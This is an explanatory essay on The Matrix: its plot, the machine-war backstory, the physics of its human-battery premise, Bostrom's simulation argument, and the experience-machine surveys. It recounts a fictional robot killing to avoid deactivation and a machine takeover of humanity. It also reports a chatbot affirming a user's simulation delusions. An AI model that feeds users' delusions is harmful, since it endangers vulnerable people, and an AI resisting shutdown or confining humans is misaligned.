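# The Matrix (1999) as a reference point for machine takeover and simulated worlds

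## What happens in the film, and why the human batteries do not work

Lana and Lilly Wachowski wrote and directed *The Matrix*, a science fiction film that Warner Bros. released in the United States on 31 March 1999. It is set in a future in which intelligent machines have defeated humanity. The machines keep most people in pods, where a computer feeds their brains a shared simulation of life in 1999. The people inside take this simulation, called the Matrix, for the real world.

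The film has become shorthand for three ideas: that our world might be a simulation, that a pleasant illusion might be worth choosing, and that machines might take control of humanity. Each idea has its own literature, and the film fits some of them better than others. Seeing where it fits requires knowing the plot, including the use of people as batteries, which viewers have complained about most.

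### The story

Thomas Anderson is a programmer at a software company who spends his nights as a hacker called Neo. He has long felt that something is wrong with the world, and he is looking for a man named Morpheus, who he thinks can tell him what "the Matrix" is. Another hacker, Trinity, brings the two together, and Morpheus offers Neo a choice of pills. If he takes the blue one, he will wake up in his own bed and believe whatever he wants. If he takes the red one, "you stay in Wonderland", according to Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the film, *The Matrix (1999)*. Morpheus promises him only the truth, and Neo has to choose before he knows what it is.

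Neo takes the red pill, which is part of a program for locating his body. He wakes in a pod of liquid with cables running into him, surrounded by countless other pods. Morpheus's crew pick him up in their hovercraft, the Nebuchadnezzar. His eyes hurt because he has never used them. Morpheus tells him the year is "closer to 2199", though nobody aboard knows exactly.

Morpheus has only fragments of the history. In the early twenty-first century people created an artificial intelligence, which produced a race of machines, and a war followed. He does not know who struck first, but he knows that humans darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines then turned to human bodies for energy, and now grow people in vast fields. One free city, Zion, survives deep underground. Crews like his send their minds back into the Matrix to find others to release. Inside, they can bend its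 physics, which is only software, but if someone dies there, their body in the pod or the ship dies too.

Programs called Agents guard the Matrix and can take over the simulated body of anyone still connected. One of them, Agent Smith, captures Morpheus and tells him during an interrogation that the first Matrix was a perfect world in which nobody suffered. People would not accept it, and "entire crops were lost", so the machines rebuilt it as the late twentieth century. Some blamed the programming language, but Smith believes that human beings define their reality through misery. He compares humanity to a virus. After sending the other Agents out of the room, he confesses that he hates the Matrix, especially its smell, and wants to escape it himself.

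Smith captures Morpheus with the help of Cypher, a member of the crew who took the red pill nine years earlier and regrets it. Over a steak dinner inside the Matrix, Cypher says he knows the steak does not exist and that "ignorance is bliss". He offers to deliver Morpheus if the machines will put his body back in a pod. He wants to wake up rich and important, perhaps as an actor, and to remember nothing. He then kills several crewmates by shooting or unplugging them, before one he has wounded kills him. Philosophers have argued a good deal over whether his preference for the simulation, murders aside, was a mistake.

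Neo and Trinity re-enter the Matrix and rescue Morpheus. Smith shoots Neo dead. Neo revives, now able to see the Matrix as code and rewrite it, and destroys Smith. The film ends with most of humanity still in the pods and Neo promising the machines that he will show people a world without their controls.

### The war before the film

Morpheus does not know who began the war, but the Wachowskis had already written the history. In an online session with fans in 1999, which *Q&A RELOADED* (2003) reproduces, they said they had done so "in a fair amount of detail" and hoped to tell it in an anime series. They told it in *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of nine animated shorts. Two of these, together called *The Second Renaissance*, present the war as a record from the machines' archive.

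In this account people build robots as servants, and the robots are content to serve. In 2090 an owner threatens a domestic robot named B1-66ER, which kills him and a mechanic who has come to deactivate it. At its trial the robot pleads self-defence, saying it did not want to die. The prosecution answers that people have a right to destroy their property, and the court agrees. Robots and human sympathisers protest in the streets, and governments order a general purge of the machines. The surviving machines establish a nation in the desert called Zero One.

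Zero One prospers, and its exports ruin the economies of the human nations. Its ambassadors ask to join the United Nations. The UN refuses, blockades the country, and in 2148 attacks it with nuclear weapons. The machines declare war on humanity as a whole only after this attack. As they advance, human leaders black out the sun in an operation called Dark Storm, and the machines begin drawing power from human bodies, including those of sympathisers who volunteer. At the surrender ceremony, the machines' envoy detonates a bomb that destroys New York.

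The backstory changes the film's moral considerably. Someone who has seen only *The Matrix* could take it for a story about machines that turn on their makers for no stated reason. In *The Second Renaissance*, the machines have a grievance. They ask for a peaceful settlement twice, through the plea in court and the application to the UN, and go to war after a nuclear attack.

### The energy budget of a pod

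Morpheus explains the pods by telling Neo that a human body generates more bioelectricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTU of heat (a BTU, or British thermal unit, is about 1,055 joules). He says that this, "combined with a form of fusion", gives the machines all the energy they need.

Neither figure is an amount of power. Voltage alone does not determine how much energy a battery can deliver, and Morpheus gives no period over which the body produces its 25,000 BTU. Even on the charitable reading that he means a day, the figure is much too high. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, quotes an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 BTU over a day, and less during sleep. To give off 25,000 BTU a day, a person floating motionless in a tank would have to eat about 6,300 kcal a day.

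Suppose instead that each person eats 2,000 kcal a day. In the long run, a resting body gives off as heat the energy it takes in as food, which is 8.4 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or about 97 watts. Any bioelectricity is already included in those 97 watts.

Most of that heat cannot be turned into work, because the body is only slightly warmer than its surroundings. An engine can convert at most a fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a body at 37°C and surroundings at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5%, so a perfect engine would get roughly 5 watts from each person. If the machines instead burned each person's food in a power plant with 40% efficiency, they would get about 39 watts.

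A planet without sunlight would be much colder than 20°C, which would help the engine a little. At 0°C the perfect engine yields about 12 watts, and the surroundings would have to fall to around −87°C before it matched the ordinary power plant.

Using more people would not make the scheme work either. Eight billion people at 5.3 watts each would supply about 42 gigawatts. Data centres alone used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). Everyone alive today could not keep those data centres running, even with engines that no engineer could build. The 42 gigawatts also leaves out the energy in the people's food, which would go in at a rate of about 775 gigawatts.

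With the sky dark, plants die and the food chain collapses, so the machines have no natural source of food for the humans. In the film, they liquefy the dead and feed them to the living, which the Wachowskis, in the fan session, called "a statement on recycling". But a corpse holds very roughly 150,000 kcal, enough to feed one person for two and a half months, so it cannot replace the decades of meals that went into it. Growing crops under lamps would take far more energy than the food contains, since plants turn only a few per cent of light into food. Even at a generous 5%, the lamps would have to give out more than 15 terawatts.

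The machines also have fusion power, which they could use to feed their captives, but that would use up some of the fusion plant's output, and the machines would have more energy without the captives.

Fans have tried to solve this problem within the story. Wheeler accepts the physical objection and looks for a political reason to keep humans. In the third film, a program explains that the machines delete any program without a purpose. Wheeler suggests that if the same law applied to people, calling them a power source would give each of them a purpose and let the machines avoid a genocide and a civil war over it. The reading is ingenious, though he admits that the Wachowskis may not have intended it. A post to the Extropians mailing list, *Re: Matrix*, suggests more simply that Morpheus learned his physics at a school inside the Matrix. This would explain his mistake, but not why the machines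 keep humans.

### Did the script first use brains as processors?

According to a popular story, the Wachowskis originally had the machines use human brains as computer processors, but the studio made them change it because audiences would not understand. This version is appealing because the brain does a great deal of computing on very little energy, and the objection about heat disappears. It also sounds like something a Hollywood studio would do. In *The Matrix*, an article for *American Cinematographer* (Probst, 1999), Lana Wachowski recalls that the script languished for years because "hardly anybody in town even understood it".

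But the evidence for it is poor. Wheeler repeats it as a "persistent rumor" and cites no draft or witness. In Probst's article, published no later than the month after the film's premiere, the cinematographer Bill Pope already describes people in pods whom the machines use "as batteries". The Wachowskis told fans there was "not much re-writing" during filming. According to *A Deleted 'Matrix' Subplot Directly Contradicts Its Sequels*, a history of the script, the final shooting script matches the finished film almost scene for scene, and the editor, Zach Staenberg, remembered that the studio's only request after a test screening was to cut five to ten minutes.

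All of this concerns the late stages of production, where a change in an earlier draft would have left no trace. However, a first draft from 1994 exists, so anyone who wants to establish the story can look there. The filmmakers have also talked openly about other changes. Dazed's *The original The Matrix script included a trans character* reports that Lilly Wachowski told the BBC that the crew member Switch was originally meant to be a man in the real world and a woman in the Matrix.

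A more likely origin of the rumour is "Goliath", a short story by Neil Gaiman. The Independent's *Fragile Things, by Neil Gaiman* describes it as a commission for the online publicity campaign before the film came out. Its narrator believes that he and everyone else are "central processing units or just cheap memory chips" for a computer the size of the world, which leaves them a small part of their brains to dream with. In Matrix Resolutions' summary *Matrix Comics*, a fan quotes the passage and guesses that this "could very well be" what the Wachowskis first intended, which is one way the rumour could have started.

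The claim about the studio has some support, because Gaiman wrote "Goliath" after reading the script, according to JWE in *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*, and might have found the processors there. He might equally have read about the batteries and thought of something better, as other writers did. The screenwriter John August proposed brains as processors in *Why do the machines need humans?* (2009), which presents the idea as his own correction to the plot, includes new dialogue for Morpheus and mentions no earlier script. In another post, August complained that the batteries felt "very first-draft", whereas in the popular story they replaced an earlier idea. Without a draft or a statement from someone who was there, the claim about the studio remains a rumour and is probably false.

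### How the film became common currency

The film still did well with audiences. It cost $63 million, earned more than $460 million worldwide, and won four Academy Awards. Several films from around the same time had a similar premise, including *Dark City* (1998) and *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999), but were less successful. SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The* attributes the difference to the Wachowskis' action plot, striking visual style, and greater focus on appealing to young people.

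"Taking the red pill" became an everyday phrase for accepting an unwelcome truth that most people prefer not to see. Antifeminist and far-right groups online later adopted it to mean converting to their views. People can now use the phrase without having seen the film or thinking of machines or simulations.

Philosophers also took up the film. Warner Bros. gave its official website a philosophy section, for which the philosopher Christopher Grau commissioned essays from colleagues. The section's introduction, Warner Bros.'s *Philosophy and The Matrix* (2003), explains that some contributors discuss the questions the film raises, beginning with the old worry that all one's experience might be illusory, while others use it as a "springboard" for their own views. Oxford University Press published the collection as *Philosophers Explore The Matrix* in 2005. SF Encyclopedia lists fifteen books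 on the film and its sequels from 2002 to 2006, and complains that most of the writers did not know how much written science fiction had already done with the same questions. One of the website's essays was by David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, who argued that people in the Matrix are not deceived in the way the film supposes.

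## Whether we are living in a simulation

The worry behind Chalmers's essay is much older than the film. In 1641 René Descartes asked how he could be sure that an evil demon was not feeding him experiences of a world that did not exist. Later philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain alive in a vat and sends it the signals it would have received from a body. The brain cannot discover this, because the results of any check would reach it through the same wires. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, says Neo is in essentially the same position at the start of the film, except that his brain is still in his body and machines replace the scientist.

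The brain-in-a-vat story alone gives people little reason to think they are in a vat. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) points out that someone can admit the possibility and still give it a negligible probability. There may be no scientists who keep brains in vats, and if there are a few, such brains are presumably rare compared with brains in skulls. Soon after the film came out, Bostrom developed the simulation argument, with which he tries to show that minds in artificial worlds might not be rare.

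### From the film to the argument

Some of the early discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for future technology traded predictions. On 12 April 1999, twelve days after the film opened, the economist Robin Hanson replied to a member who thought that virtual reality would be like the Matrix. In *Re: Matrix Shmatrix*, Hanson predicted that most virtual reality would not involve role-playing, and that most role-playing would not faithfully reproduce history. He expected few of the people re-enacting history to forget that they were doing so, and hardly any of those to spend decades in a re-enactment with thousands of others. Most people would know what year it was and use the technology for things like shopping, travel and sales meetings.

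These are good reasons to doubt that many people will end up like Neo. They matter less if a simulation's inhabitants are part of the program, since a simulated person has no earlier life to forget.

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) told the list that films such as *The Matrix* had popularized the idea that we might be living in a simulation, but that he had never seen anyone ask how a person who took it seriously should live. In the essay, he imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, made so that one visitor from the future can attend. If the visitor wanders off into the city, the program might erase the other guests and generate people in the street instead. A guest who suspected this and wanted to survive would try to keep the party lively and discourage anyone from leaving, and would not bother saving for retirement. More generally, Hanson advises people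 who might be in a simulation to live more for today, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around them happy.

Bostrom answered on the same day. In *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* he listed three propositions and said he had shown in "my paper" that at least one was true. The version of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* on his website (Bostrom, 2001) gives May 2001 as its original date, but a draft must have been circulating by March. Hanson confirms this in a note at the end of his essay, where he says that the essay was prompted directly by reading Bostrom's paper and indirectly by films including *The Matrix*.

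The film had some influence on Hanson, but there is no similar evidence for Bostrom. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) recalls that he had been studying probability and future technology, tried a rough version of the argument on colleagues at conferences for a couple of years, and worked out the final structure during a trip to the gym at Yale. He does not mention the film, though the dates would allow for an influence.

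### The simulation argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become technologically mature, or "posthuman".
2. Almost no mature civilisations run ancestor-simulations, meaning simulations of their own past detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious.
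3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

If the last proposition is true, we are almost certainly in a simulation too. The argument does not settle which of the propositions is true.

To see why they cannot all be false, suppose that an average of H people live in a civilisation before it matures. An ancestor-simulation replays that history, so it also contains H people. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that mature, f_I the fraction of mature ones that run ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. For every H people outside simulations, there are then f_P × f_I × N × H people inside them. H cancels, and the fraction of people who live in simulations is

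f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

If 1% of civilisations mature, 1% of those run ancestor-simulations, and each of these runs a million, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. If both fractions were one in ten thousand instead, the product would be 0.01 and only about 1% of people would be in simulations. When N is huge, f_sim can stay small only if at least one of the fractions is tiny. The first two propositions describe these two possibilities.

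H, the average number of early inhabitants per civilisation, cancels only if the civilisations that run simulations had about as many as the others. If they had a thousandth as many, the 99% in the example would fall to about 9%. It would return to 99% if N, the average number of simulations per civilisation, were a thousand times larger.

Bostrom expects N to be huge because he calculates that a large enough computer could simulate human history very quickly. He estimates that reproducing a human brain's activity takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Multiplying this by 100 billion people living for 50 years each gives about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations for the mental history of humanity. (He prints a range about ten times lower, which makes no practical difference.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might manage 10⁴² operations per second, so even the high estimate would take it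 only about 15 microseconds. He thinks simulating the physical world would add little, because the program could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked.

Bostrom's argument assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. The 66 experts who answered the question in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median probability of 90% that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle. That gives Bostrom some support, but his argument needs the more specific claim that copying a brain's computations, perhaps down to individual synapses, is enough to produce consciousness.

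He also assumes that if a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are in simulations, and we have no information about which group we belong to, we should assign a probability of x to being in one. He compares this to a DNA sequence with no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should think there is a 60% chance that you do, however different you are from other people.

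Some philosophers reply that we have relevant evidence because someone who sees a wooden desk has different evidence from a simulated person, who can only see a simulation of one. Chalmers answers with an example in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. Suppose you know that nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are perfect holograms, and you are looking at a real one. You should still be 90% confident that it is a hologram, because you cannot tell that it is real. But the example is only persuasive to someone who already accepts the statistics about simulated people, and the first two propositions are ways of rejecting them.

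Bostrom has never claimed that we are probably in a simulation. In the 2003 paper he divides his confidence roughly evenly among the three propositions, which would give the simulation hypothesis a probability of about a third. Two years later, in *Why Make a Matrix?*, he thought a probability of "something like 20%" was reasonable. In the 2025 FAQ he says the probability is substantial but declines to give a number because it might suggest false precision. He would change his mind if we were about to start running ancestor-simulations ourselves, since that would be strong evidence against the first two propositions.

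### How the argument differs from the film

Bostrom has borrowed the film's name freely but mocks its plot. In the subtitle of his newspaper essay *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2003) describes the probability "that You Are Living in a Matrix" as "Quite High", but in the essay he calls the idea of machines keeping brains in tanks for power "ridiculous".

The people in Bostrom's version have no bodies in pods, because their brains are part of the program. He thinks this would be more efficient than feeding signals to biological brains. Their closest equivalent in the film is therefore Agent Smith, who exists only as software, rather than Neo. Bostrom's argument also depends on an assumption that the film doesn't need, which is that computation can produce consciousness. If it cannot, his simulated people have no experiences and his argument fails, but Neo, who has a biological brain,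 could still be in the Matrix.

The makers of a simulation need not be at war with anyone. Bostrom suggests that they might be historians who want to know how history could have gone differently, artists, or companies selling holidays in the past. Waking up in a pod would not prove that you had reached the real world. Neo knows that simulations exist and that most people never notice theirs, so he ought to suspect that the ship he wakes up to, the Nebuchadnezzar, is simulated too. Many viewers suspected this when he stopped the machines with his mind outside the Matrix at the end of the second film, although the third film ruled it out.

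### Whether Neo is wrong about his hair

Suppose that we are in a simulation after all. The sceptic concludes that nearly everything we believe is false: we have no hands, and there are no tables. Chalmers disagrees. He uses "a matrix", in lower case, for any artificially designed computer simulation of a world, and the "Matrix Hypothesis" for the claim that I am in one and always have been. He argues that this amounts to three claims about what the world is like:

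- Beings outside physical space and time created it and everything in it. Many religious people believe this without doubting that tables exist.
- Physical processes consist of computation at a level below particles. Learning this would be like learning that molecules consist of atoms, which did not show that there are no molecules.
- Our minds are outside physical space but exchange signals with our bodies in it. Descartes held a similar view, and on that view people still have bodies.

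None of these three claims makes ordinary beliefs false, and Chalmers sees no reason why they would do so together. Combined with the claim that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, they describe exactly the situation of someone in a matrix. Such a person correctly believes that there are tables, though they are wrong about what tables are ultimately made of.

Chalmers answers the obvious objection that a simulated storm is not a storm by arguing that any computation detailed enough to simulate all of physics could also have been what physics consists of. On his view, the computation must have the right structure and cause our experiences, but it makes no difference who set it up or why.

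This is why he thinks that Neo, before taking the red pill, is right to believe he has hair, even though his body in the pod is bald. Neo learned the word "hair" inside the Matrix, where it refers to virtual hair, which he has. For the same reason, the child who tells Neo that there is no spoon is mistaken. The argument does not make every belief held in a simulation true. If someone plugged you into a simulation of Las Vegas yesterday, your belief that you are in Las Vegas would be false, because your words still refer to the world where you grew up. And if the Matrix began recently, its inhabitants are wrong about most of their history.

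Peter Lloyd (2008), in *Una crítica al ensayo de David Chalmers “La Matrix como Metafísica”*, objects that such beliefs are true within the Matrix but not without qualification. He also sees a problem when people move between the two worlds, a case Chalmers deliberately sets aside. For example, after his release, Neo might tell a crewmate born in Zion that he used to have hair. The crewmate would take him to mean the kind of hair that grows in Zion, and would think the claim false.

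Chalmers defended his position again in 2024, against other critics. The philosopher Terry Horgan holds that experience acquaints us directly with space, so a brain in a vat is wrong about where things are. Chalmers compares space with colour, arguing that apples are red even though physics gives us no reason to think they have the simple, painted-on redness we seem to see. Likewise, people have heights even though relativity conflicts with the absolute space we seem to see. In a simulation, he argues, whatever plays the role of distance is distance. Someone who thinks "hair" or "distance" refers to a particular kind of thing, whatever role it plays, will side with Lloyd and Horgan.

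### The energy a simulation would need

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) argues that physics rules the idea out. He starts from a limit on how much information a region of space can contain and the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit. Describing the visible universe in full would take about 10³⁰ times more energy than the universe contains. Describing the Earth alone would take roughly the energy released by converting all the stars of a globular cluster into energy.

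Vazza then considers a coarser simulation of Earth. Physicists have detected neutrinos that pass through the planet with energies of around 10¹⁷ electronvolts, and he calculates that a simulation would need a resolution of about 10⁻²¹ centimetres to reproduce them. Storing this simulation would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But running it would require tiny time steps, and in the published version of the paper he finds that even a black hole, used as the fastest computer physics allows, would need a geologically long time to simulate a single second.

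These results assume that the simulators live under our laws of physics. When Vazza varied the physical constants at random, he found many combinations that would make the coarse Earth feasible. He also assumes that the program computes the whole planet at the same fine resolution. Bostrom replies that a simulation only has to look right to the people inside it. Vazza makes a similar concession when he allows the simulators to invent data for astronomers, and they could presumably do the same for neutrino detectors.

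Applying Vazza's rule to brains alone gives a far smaller energy requirement. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation in the high estimate for humanity's mental history erased a thousand bits, the total would be about 4 × 10¹⁹ joules, a billionth of what Vazza needs just to store his coarse Earth. That total excludes the energy needed to simulate the brains' surroundings, and real computers use much more energy than the theoretical minimum. Still, Vazza's calculation counts against simulating all of the planet's physics, which Bostrom never proposed.

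### Threats from outside and glitches within

The film also gave people a way to talk about powers beyond known physics. In "Pascal's Mugging", a 2007 post, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. Someone outside a simulation might be able to hold that many hostages, even though it would be impossible in the universe we observe. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number of victims is large enough, even a tiny chance that it is real produces an enormous expected loss, so by a simple calculation of expected value you should pay. Yudkowsky regarded this conclusion as a problem for that way of making decisions.

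The phrase "a glitch in the Matrix" comes from a scene in which Neo sees the same cat walk past twice, a sign that the machines have changed something. Bostrom has heard from people who believe they have noticed glitches, including a man who saw flickering pixels in his bathroom mirror. He points out that people would report such things whether or not we were in a simulation, since hallucinations and mistakes are common. Anyone able to simulate conscious minds could probably also hide an error by rewinding the program or editing witnesses' memories.

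Some scientists have looked for subtler signs. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists rounding errors in the laws of physics among the possible traces of a simulation. Vazza describes an earlier proposal to check whether the most energetic cosmic rays arrive in a pattern that reveals a grid underlying space. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude method, so failing to find a grid would tell us little.

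Belief in a simulation can also do harm. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who began discussing simulation theory with ChatGPT in May 2025. He said the chatbot distorted his sense of reality and almost killed him. Longreads (2025) quotes one of its replies: "This world wasn't built for you. It was built to contain you." The reply also told him he was waking up. The blogger John Gruber (2025) objects that the report shows ChatGPT feeding Torres's delusions, but not causing them. The reply follows the film's plot rather than Bostrom's argument, in which the simulation need not be a prison and a simulated person has no body elsewhere to wake up in.

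## Whether a pleasant illusion is worth choosing

Cypher knows which world is real and still wants to go back to the simulated one. In 1974, 25 years before the film, the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether such a wish could be reasonable.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while in fact you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He asked whether you should plug in for life.

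His argument is usually taken as an attack on hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Bramble (2016) reduces it to two premises in *The Experience Machine*: if hedonism were true, plugging in would be best for you, but plugging in would not be best for you. It follows that hedonism is false. The same reasoning applies to any theory on which nothing matters except how a life feels from the inside.

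Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine, and *In Defense of Truth* (Erion and Smith, 2002) applies them to the film. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is "an indeterminate blob", neither kind nor brave. We also want contact with reality, which the machine can only simulate.

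In 1989 Nozick revised the story. Users now stay in the machine for life and forget that they plugged in, instead of coming out every two years to choose their next experiences. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everyone else can have one too, so neither fear of the operators nor a duty to look after others is a reason to refuse.

Cypher asks for much the same thing, including forgetting that he chose it. Erion and Smith think he wrongly assumes that only pleasure makes life worth living, and they call his decision immoral. But he could care about reality and still make the same choice, if he thought that nine years of being hunted by machines was too much to endure for it.

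Several features of the film make Cypher's choice look worse than the one Nozick describes. The machines that would provide his new life are captors who farm human beings, and he betrays his friends in exchange for it. Almost everyone else in the Matrix was born into it and never chose it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, features like these make the film a poor guide to the thought experiment, because viewers bring in a wish not to be exploited, which Nozick's friendly aliens were meant to exclude.

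Another difference favours Cypher. The Matrix connects real people to one another, whereas the people you meet in an experience machine are simulated. If Cypher became an actor in the Matrix, he would have a real audience.

### What people say they would choose

Nozick expected his readers to refuse the experience machine, and for decades philosophers mostly assumed they would. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tested this by surveying first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71% of their participants refused.

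Some of the students in Weijers's survey refused the machine for reasons that have little to do with the value of reality. About a third of those who refused ignored part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine might break. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people. And 9% said roughly that coming out every two years would be depressing, an objection a hedonist could make.

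De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, turned the question round. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and to say whether they would unplug. This is roughly Neo's position, except that Neo has to choose a pill before anyone tells him what he is leaving. De Brigard gave each group of 24 a different account of the life waiting outside:

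- When it was life as a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, 13% chose reality.
- When he told them nothing about it, 54% did.
- When it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did.

The 13% figure represents three students who would rather be in prison than in a simulation, but it is often quoted without mentioning the prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, gives it as the result for people who imagine being already connected, next to the large majority who refuse to plug in. Leaving out the prison makes the preference for reality seem almost to disappear once people start from inside the machine. When the story didn't include a prison, about half wanted to leave.

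De Brigard explains his results by status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's current situation. Psychologists have also found this bias in much more ordinary choices. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey. Only about 10% swapped, although they could do so freely and chance alone should have given roughly half of them the item they liked less. If people also overvalue the life they happen to have, they will refuse to enter the machine when they are outside it and refuse to leave when they are inside. The Monaco result fits this well, since half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious.

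With only 24 students per group, the margin of error on each of the two higher figures is about 20 percentage points, so the difference between 50% and 54% is too small to be meaningful. It is also hard to see how status quo bias could explain the half who left, since they gave up everything they had ever known for a life they knew nothing about except that it was real. Some may have assumed it would resemble their present life, but in another version de Brigard ruled this out, and about 41% still chose to unplug.

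Reversing the question also reverses the bias, because the machine becomes the familiar option. Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions with a story about a stranger named Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Weijers asked 77 students what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 55% chose the machine.

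The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's scenario, and not all of the increase comes from status quo bias. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) breaks the increase down using the intermediate versions Weijers tested. Removing distractions from Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the two worlds for another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, but dividing the past equally, the change aimed most directly at that bias, produced less than a third of the increase.

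The Boris result is also a problem for hedonists. The machine offers him much more enjoyment, so hedonism implies that everyone should have chosen it for him, but 45% did not. The majority who did choose it need not be hedonists either. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that someone can think reality matters but that a large enough amount of pleasure matters more. Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality.

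The survey had no option for "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a serious mistake. Rowland replies that participants had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said they were indifferent. That seems fair, but even someone who is almost sure that hedonism is true should choose reality when they give up nothing by doing so, in case hedonism is false. The result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but little evidence of how much.

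People may also be attached to their family and friends, not just to reality or the status quo. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that de Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by unplugging, and that it is rational to want to keep them. Weijers later asked 140 Americans about a machine that would give them enhanced copies of their favourite people, and 58% refused it. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all moved into separate machines, and 32% refused. Family and friends seem to be a large part of why many people would stay in reality.

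Bramble thinks Nozick could accept all the evidence of bias in our choices, because Nozick's claim was about which life is best for someone, not which one they would pick. That is true, but the claim rests on readers finding it obvious, and bias could affect that too. The surveys suggest that most people value reality but many would give it up for enough pleasure or to escape a bad enough life, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Nozick's followers drew.

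Cypher wants to return to the Matrix to escape a bad life, and many people in his place would want the same, leaving aside what he does to his friends. His position is close to de Brigard's prison version, in which 87% preferred the machine, although they would be staying in it rather than returning. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), people who had felt depressed during the past week were also more likely to plug in, though Weijers warned that he had looked at many variables and had not yet corrected for this.

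### What would be bad about living in the Matrix

Nozick answers that people in the Matrix have lost contact with reality. Chalmers, who thinks simulated objects are real, can reply that these people are in contact with a reality made of computation. He is tempted by the view that life in a simulation is roughly as good as life in a matching world that isn't simulated, as long as the other people have minds. The unsimulated world might have a small advantage because it has nature or because it is at the most fundamental level of reality.

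The condition about other minds is important. The Matrix meets it because many conscious people share the simulation, but the philosopher Grace Helton argues that many simulations might contain only one conscious person, perhaps because they would need less computing power or because their makers did not want to create more people who could suffer. Nobody that person loved could love them back. Chalmers agrees that this would be very bad, but doubts that we are likely to be in such a simulation. One simulation with a billion conscious people contains a thousand times as many conscious people as a million simulations with one each.

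Pryor's *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix* starts from the intuition that people inside the Matrix are worse off than those outside, even though they don't know it. He thinks the worst harm is political, because the people inside are slaves and the machines have the final say over what happens to them and their society. If he is right, giving the inhabitants control of the Matrix would do more good than unplugging them.

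In another essay for the film's official website, Hubert and Stephen Dreyfus argue that the simulation harms its inhabitants by limiting what they can create. Drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, they value people's ability to open up radically new ways of living, and a simulation built to reproduce the late twentieth century leaves no room for that. Their objection goes further than Pryor's because it would apply even if a kind operator had fixed the possibilities in advance. It may not apply to every simulation, though, since a program that reproduced physics and left people alone might allow as much novelty as the world outside.

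The economist Robin Hanson judges Cypher less harshly. In "Was Cypher Right? Part I: Why We Stay in Our Matrix", a chapter in a collection by Gerrold, Schuchardt and colleagues, he argues that evolution has left us deceived about our own motives, and that we show little desire to lose these comfortable illusions. If Hanson is right, many viewers who despise Cypher are making a milder version of the same choice, but that doesn't show that Cypher chose well.

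### Confinement for people's own good

The machines in the film keep people for energy and care about their happiness only because people die when they are unhappy. But Agent Smith says that the first Matrix was a perfect world and that its inhabitants rejected it. His story suggests a different plot, in which a machine confines people because it is trying to do them good.

Bad design by the machines is a simpler explanation for the failure of the first Matrix than Smith's conclusion that human beings need misery. Nozick's machine has an optional random device for people who want uncertainty, and the one in Weijers's story includes occasional grief and hard struggles. A machine designed with a good understanding of people could give them as much difficulty as they needed, so the first Matrix's failure is no reason to expect a better one to fail.

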